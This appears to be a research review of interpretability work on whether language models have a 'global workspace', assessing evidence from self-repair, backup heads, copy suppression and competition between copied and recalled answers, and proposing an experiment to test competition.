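Anthropic published three invited commentaries alongside the paper, by Dehaene and Naccache, Butlin and colleagues, and Nanda. According to Anthropic's introduction to the commentaries, Nanda independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. In *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, Nanda accepts that models have a "cognitive space" that serves as working memory for intermediate results, and considers the lens a useful but limited way to read it. This view is closer to Tait's reading of the J-space as a working memory than to the view that it is a full global workspace.

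Wang and Reid repeated much of the original study on Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary 64-layer transformer. Swapping the hidden concept in two-hop questions changed 52% of answers, close to the 54 to 70% that Gurnee and colleagues found in three Claude models. Swaps that had to work for several questions succeeded in 42% of trials, compared with 40% in the original study. The response to ambiguous inputs was again sharp. Removal had a smaller effect, as the model kept 64% of its correct answers when Wang and Reid deleted the ten directions that best described the stream, compared with 97% when they deleted directions for random tokens. They did not repeat all the tasks, so this does not contradict the near-zero result for two-hop questions in Claude.

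Two findings did not carry over to Qwen. It never reported a concept that the researchers had planted in it, whereas Claude did so in most trials. When Qwen read lists of words, the lens found on average 0.7 of the words in the workspace layers. Another way of reading the same layers found 2.0, so estimates of capacity depend a good deal on the method. Wang and Reid's claim that the lens cannot detect content that is not affecting the next token seems too strong, because the lens averages over many texts and can recognise a direction that usually affects the output even when it is not doing so. It did this when Claude thought about citrus fruit while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens would still miss content in a form that rarely affects the output.

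Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, extended the lens to several families of models that process images as well as text. Changing the concepts the lens found altered the models' answers to multi-step questions. The effects were generally stronger when Huang and Wang represented a concept by a set of related tokens rather than by its name alone. This suggests that experiments with one token per concept, including most of Anthropic's, underestimate how much a model relies on the representation, and that removing a single token's direction leaves part of the concept in place.

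According to the newsletter article *Anthropic's global workvibes theory*, the neuroscientist Erik Hoel rejects the comparison with a workspace, objecting that Anthropic dropped most of the theory's requirements except those that naturally accompany reportability. His objection has some force. The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so it's no surprise that they control the model's reports about itself. It is more surprising that the direction for "spider" controls whether the model answers 8 or 6, because the lens selected it only for its effect on the word "spider". Hoel also calls the theory unfalsifiable. That criticism is harder to defend when applied to the experiments, because they could have shown that the parts of a concept outside the J-space, which carry most of its variance, change the answer just as well.

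The objection is stronger against the claim that flexible thought needs the J-space and automatic processing does not. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict which tasks will need the J-space, and they suggest that one might define automatic processing in a language model as whatever does not need it. The claim could never fail under that definition. To test the claim properly, researchers would have to classify new tasks as flexible or automatic on other grounds before removing the J-space.

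## Whether compensation is a form of competition

One could also read self-repair as evidence for a workspace. Perhaps a backup head contributes little in the intact model because another head has already won access to the output, and removing that head lets the backup through. *Copy Suppression* reports some evidence for this reading. In the circuit that completes a name, the name movers, which normally supply the answer, reduce the attention that backup heads pay to the name.

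However, suppression is not always competition. When the sun warms a room, a thermostat turns down the radiator, but the two heat sources are not competing for anything.

### What competition for access would need

Huang and Wang explain the theory's idea of competition with a well-known experiment in which people counting basketball passes fail to notice someone in a gorilla suit. The workspace has limited room and the counting task gives priority to information about the passes, so information about the gorilla may not enter the workspace.

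This example has four features that any competition for access should share. The contents are rivals, since they would lead to different reports. They need the same limited resource. The stronger one content is, the more it suppresses the other. The rest of the system cannot use the losing content at all, rather than just being less influenced by it. The neuronal version of the theory adds ignition, the threshold effect that *The Ignition Index* (2026) aims to measure in language models.

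None of the known mechanisms of self-repair has all four features:

| Mechanism | Rival contents | Limited shared resource | Stronger rival suppresses more | Loser excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup heads | rarely | none found | yes | no |
| Copy suppression | not required | none found | no, it lowers the leader | no |
| Final normalization | not required | yes, the divisor | no, it lowers all scores alike | no |
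| Counterweights | yes, true and false | none found | yes, in proportion | no |

### Rival carriers and rival contents

A name mover head and a backup head usually carry the same answer, so they compete over which head delivers it. If the backup is inactive whenever the name mover is active, the answer still reaches the output, and no different answer has been blocked.

If an ablation let through content that had lost the competition, the model's answer should change to that content, but in self-repair the answer stays the same. One of the eight heads labelled as backups in GPT-2 small prefers "John", but releasing that head would work against "Mary", so it could not explain why "Mary" stays ahead. The backups are also not fully excluded from carrying the answer in the intact model, where they already contribute about a third as much as they do once the name movers are removed.

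Copy suppression weakens the leading prediction, whereas in a competition the leading prediction should suppress its rivals. *Copy Suppression* also measured each head's effect on entropy, which is higher when the model spreads its probability over more tokens. Most heads lower entropy, as expected of components that help settle on an answer, but head 10.7 and the other negative heads raise it. These heads act more like a check on the leading prediction than a mechanism for selecting one.

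Normalization comes closest to a limited shared resource. It divides everything in the residual stream by the same number, so a large output from one head weakens the effect of all the others. But the final normalization rescales every logit by the same factor, so it cannot change their order.

Normalization inside the network could do more, because each layer also normalizes the stream before reading it. Suppose the stream holds two contents in perpendicular directions, one with strength 4 and the other with strength 3. The stream's length is 5, so after division the weaker content has a strength of 0.60. If the stronger content grows to 10, the length becomes 10.4 and the weaker content drops to 0.29. A neuron that responds only above 0.5 would no longer detect it. This would be real competition, since the normalized length is fixed and one content's growth weakens the other. But it can't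 explain most of what the backup heads do, because they kept about four fifths of their growth in influence when Gong and colleagues fixed the scale of every normalization step.

Counterweights are in one respect the best candidates for competition, because Ahmad and colleagues found them in a task with two rival verdicts, "true" and "false". But the same slope describes a counterweight's response to both kinds of statement. It opposes whichever verdict the core neurons support, so it does not represent one side of a contest. Its response is also roughly proportional to the core's signal, at least on average, whereas ignition would require a jump.

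### Why suppression between layers runs one way

Two areas of the brain can inhibit each other back and forth until one stops firing, but two layers of a transformer can't do this within one forward pass because the model computes its layers in order. Each layer reads only what earlier layers have written to the residual stream, so a head in layer 9 can affect a head in layer 11, but not the reverse.

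Suppose two components each have a certain strength, and suppression subtracts one component's output from the other's, stopping at zero.

| Strength of earlier and later component | Outputs with mutual suppression | Outputs with one-way suppression |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.0 and 0 | 1.0 and 0 |
| 0.5 and 1.0 | 0 and 1.0 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Under mutual suppression, the stronger component dominates wherever it is, but under one-way suppression, the earlier component keeps its full output even when it is weaker. Both look like competition when the earlier component is stronger, and most self-repair experiments test that case. They remove a strong early component and find that a later one contributes more. Detecting mutual suppression would require strengthening the later component and checking whether the earlier one weakens. It won't, because later components in a transformer cannot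 affect earlier ones within a forward pass.

Contents are less restricted than components in how they can compete. Suppose the stream holds "Google" at a strength of 1.0 and "Apple" at 0.9, and each layer lowers each content by half the strength of the other. After one layer the strengths are 0.55 and 0.40, after two they are 0.35 and 0.13, and after three "Apple" is gone. A stack of layers can therefore imitate a competition that the brain would settle through feedback. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* points out that a feedforward network can reproduce what a recurrent one does, for as many steps as it has layers. In the same paper's ambiguous-input test, a blend of two countries turned into one or the other a little over a third of the way through Claude's layers, which may be an example of this.

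Heads cannot suppress one another within a layer, because they all read the same input and the model adds their outputs. Tokens do compete inside each head, however, because its attention weights must add up to one. If a head scores "Mary" and "John" equally, each gets half of the attention that the two share. Raising the score of "John" by 1 cuts the share of "Mary" to 27%. But every head divides its own attention separately, so a name that gets little attention in one head can get more in another.

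When a transformer generates text, its later layers can indirectly affect its earlier ones. A head in layer 5 can read earlier positions, but only what the layers before layer 5 wrote there. Layer 20's output can reach layer 5 only by influencing which token the model generates and then takes as input.

Gurnee and colleagues found signs that newer words displace older ones as a model reads. They gave Claude lists of 80 words in four blocks, each from a single category, and used the Jacobian lens to see which words were present in the J-space. Words from a category appeared at the start of its block and disappeared within a few words of the next block. In another list, a single colour after eight animals removed most of the animals. Words remained present as long as their category continued, so the new category cleared them, not the passage of time.

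This is better evidence of limited room than anything in the self-repair experiments, but it is weaker than the gorilla example. The model can still use attention to retrieve the animals from the stream at earlier positions. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model to think about two concepts at once, it could represent both at the same position. They have not identified what causes a representation to enter the J-space, so it is unknown whether the colours push the animals out or the model simply stops writing them.

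### The first capable head does the job

Rushing and Nanda offer an explanation of backup heads that requires no rivals. On their iterative inference hypothesis, in which successive layers refine a rough prediction, a task such as copying a name goes through these steps:

1. An early component writes a signal that the task needs doing.
2. Several heads, in different layers, are able to do it.
3. The earliest of them to read the signal does the task, and probably also writes a signal that the task is complete.
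4. Later heads that could have done it find nothing left to do.

On the iterative account, removing the first head leaves the task undone, so a later head can do it. Competition would also explain why the later head is inactive in the intact model, but the reason would be the earlier head's strength. On the iterative account, order matters most, so a weak early head could keep a strong later one inactive, provided the early head completed the task.

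The hypothesis fits the observation that a model builds its prediction gradually and can be fairly accurate even without its last layer. More specific support comes from heads that respond to their own output. Rushing and Nanda recorded a head's output, then ran the model again with that output added to the residual stream that the head reads. When they did this for head 21.1 in GPT-2 medium, adding the output at one, three and five times its original size, the head's contribution to the prediction fell roughly in proportion. They call such heads self-repressing. A head whose output includes a signal that the task is complete should behave this way.

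The experiment's result could have other explanations. Some heads are self-reinforcing (they contribute more when they read their own output), and others show a mixture of the two responses. Adding a large vector also increases the residual stream's norm, so the normalization before the head shrinks everything else the head reads. An unrelated vector of the same norm might therefore weaken the head too, and the experiment would need to test one as a control. The response is also proportional, so it resembles a counterweight more than a switch that turns off when a task is complete.

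Rushing and Nanda also question whether backup heads are a separate kind of head. They saw the supposed backups copy names in ordinary text as part of normal processing. The backups also copy the name in the test sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read, which suggests that both groups respond to the same cue. This result fits the iterative account and competition equally well, because the substituted stream lacks both the signal that the task is complete and any signal by which a winning head would suppress the others.

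An experiment on Pythia-410M in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* comes closer to testing how the signal travels. The researchers removed ten retrieval heads, which fetch information from earlier in the text, one at a time. As they did so, the backup heads' net response grew and copy suppression declined almost to nothing. They then left the retrieval heads in place but deleted the retrieval heads' direct contribution from the inputs of selected later heads. The copy-suppressing heads still responded, so they seem to read the retrieval heads' output directly. The backup heads, which had contributed more when the retrieval heads were removed, now changed very little or contributed slightly less.

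This counts against a simple version of iterative inference, in which a backup reads a completion signal directly from the head that did the task. It counts equally against a simple version of competition, in which the winner suppresses the backup directly. The signal might pass through components in between, or reach the backups by several routes, so that cutting one has little effect. The two models may also differ, since the weights in GPT-2 small connect the name movers directly to the backups' attention. Most backups in GPT-2 small hardly respond to the direction that raises the logit of "Mary", so a separate completion signal remains possible there.

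Rushing and Nanda describe evidence against their own hypothesis. Previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to have replacements, and other functions depend on layers running in a particular order. In the name circuit, the heads that steer attention away from "John" can work only after earlier heads have detected the repetition, and are useful only if a name mover follows, so a head near the end of the network could not replace them. Iterative inference is therefore more plausible for the last step of a circuit, such as copying a name to the output, than for earlier steps.

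### When the text and the model's memory disagree

The best evidence for competition comes from prompts that support two different answers. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, tested GPT-2 small on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model can copy "Google" from the prompt or recall "Apple" from its training, so the two mechanisms promote different answers rather than the same answer by different routes. The model favoured the copied answer on 96% of 10,000 prompts.

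The heads that promoted this answer most strongly were 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 and 10.10. The first three are the name movers from the name circuit, and the fourth is one of their backups. The two negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, opposed this answer and together accounted for about 70% of everything in the network that favoured the fact. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, but did not raise the logit of "Apple".

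A few components strongly influenced which answer the model gave. When Ortu and colleagues removed both negative heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they multiplied these heads' attention to the copied answer by five, it rose to about 50%. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) reports a similar result for false statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of Poland is London". Rescaling one head made a model give the answer from the text 88% of the time. So some parts of a transformer help determine which of two competing answers it outputs, and the negative heads do this by suppressing the copied answer.

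But these heads suppress a copied token even when it is correct. In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one and strengthened the same heads. If the heads suppressed only false answers, this should not have reduced accuracy. Yet GPT-2 gave the correct answer less than 90% of the time when the researchers multiplied the attention by five, and less than 70% when they multiplied it by ten. Pythia-6.9B also fell below 70% at ten, and its other answers were mostly "the" or "also".

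Weakening the leading answer did not reliably make the model give the other one, either. In 62% of the prompts for GPT-2, the subject's name contained the true answer, as when a product's name includes its maker. On these prompts, multiplying the attention by ten led the model to give the true answer 71% of the time. On the others, it gave the true answer 23% of the time and neither answer 45% of the time. If the two answers had been competing for a single place, the model should have given "Apple" more often once "Google" was weakened. Such strong attention may disrupt the model in other ways, but this setting produced the highest overall rate of true answers for GPT-2.

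Ortu and colleagues' measurements also count against exclusion. The logits of both answers rose steadily through the layers, from below 1 to around 15, and the copied answer pulled ahead gradually after the fifth layer. The losing answer's logit was still close to the copied answer's at the end. Its rise does not show that support for it grew in absolute terms, because a rise shared by most of the vocabulary would not affect the probabilities. The researchers' intervention also left all the other attention weights unchanged, so when the copied answer lost, it was not because something else had taken its share of a limited resource.

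The small number of influential heads may be specific to some models. Dotsinski and Thakur (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings but saw much less specialization among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B. They also found that the logit of the copied answer dropped markedly when the prompt did not repeat the statement word for word. Some of the competition in the original prompts is probably just strong copying of a repeated sentence.

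### An experiment with two rival answers

An experimenter could still use prompts of this kind to test whether compensation involves competition, by comparing cases where the two sources disagree with cases where they agree. Pythia-6.9B would be a better choice than GPT-2 because it recalls more facts. Of Campregher and colleagues' 10,000 prompts for that model, the test should use the 7,145 in which the subject does not reveal the true answer.

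Each prompt would have two versions, one in which the text says that Google developed the iPhone and one in which it says that Apple did. The experimenter would turn down the heads that copy the answer from the text, in small steps, and record how much the heads that recall the fact contribute to "Apple". The recalling heads would have to be in later layers, since they could not respond otherwise. The three accounts predict different results for these heads:

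| Account | Text says "Apple" | Text says "Google" |
|---|---|---|
| Copy suppression alone | no change | no change |
| Completed task | contribute more | contribute more |
| Competition between contents | no change | contribute more |

If copy suppression were the whole explanation, only the suppressing heads would respond. If the recalling heads are inactive because the task is already complete, they should stay inactive whether or not the completed answer matches theirs, whereas competition should hold them back only when the answers differ. The experimenter should hold the normalization scales fixed throughout and examine each prompt separately to see whether the response is gradual or sudden. A sudden rise in the version with "Google" would be the first evidence that self-repair involves something like ignition.

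A further step would test whether the losing answer is excluded from the output. While "Google" is ahead, the experimenter could replace the representation of "Apple" in the later layers with that of "Microsoft". If the losing answer is excluded, the replacement should not change the output. If the score of "Microsoft" rises, the losing representation was still contributing, and the model was adding up evidence for both answers instead of admitting only one. In models like Llama, where no small group of heads dominates, both steps would have to work on shared directions in the residual stream or on large groups of heads.
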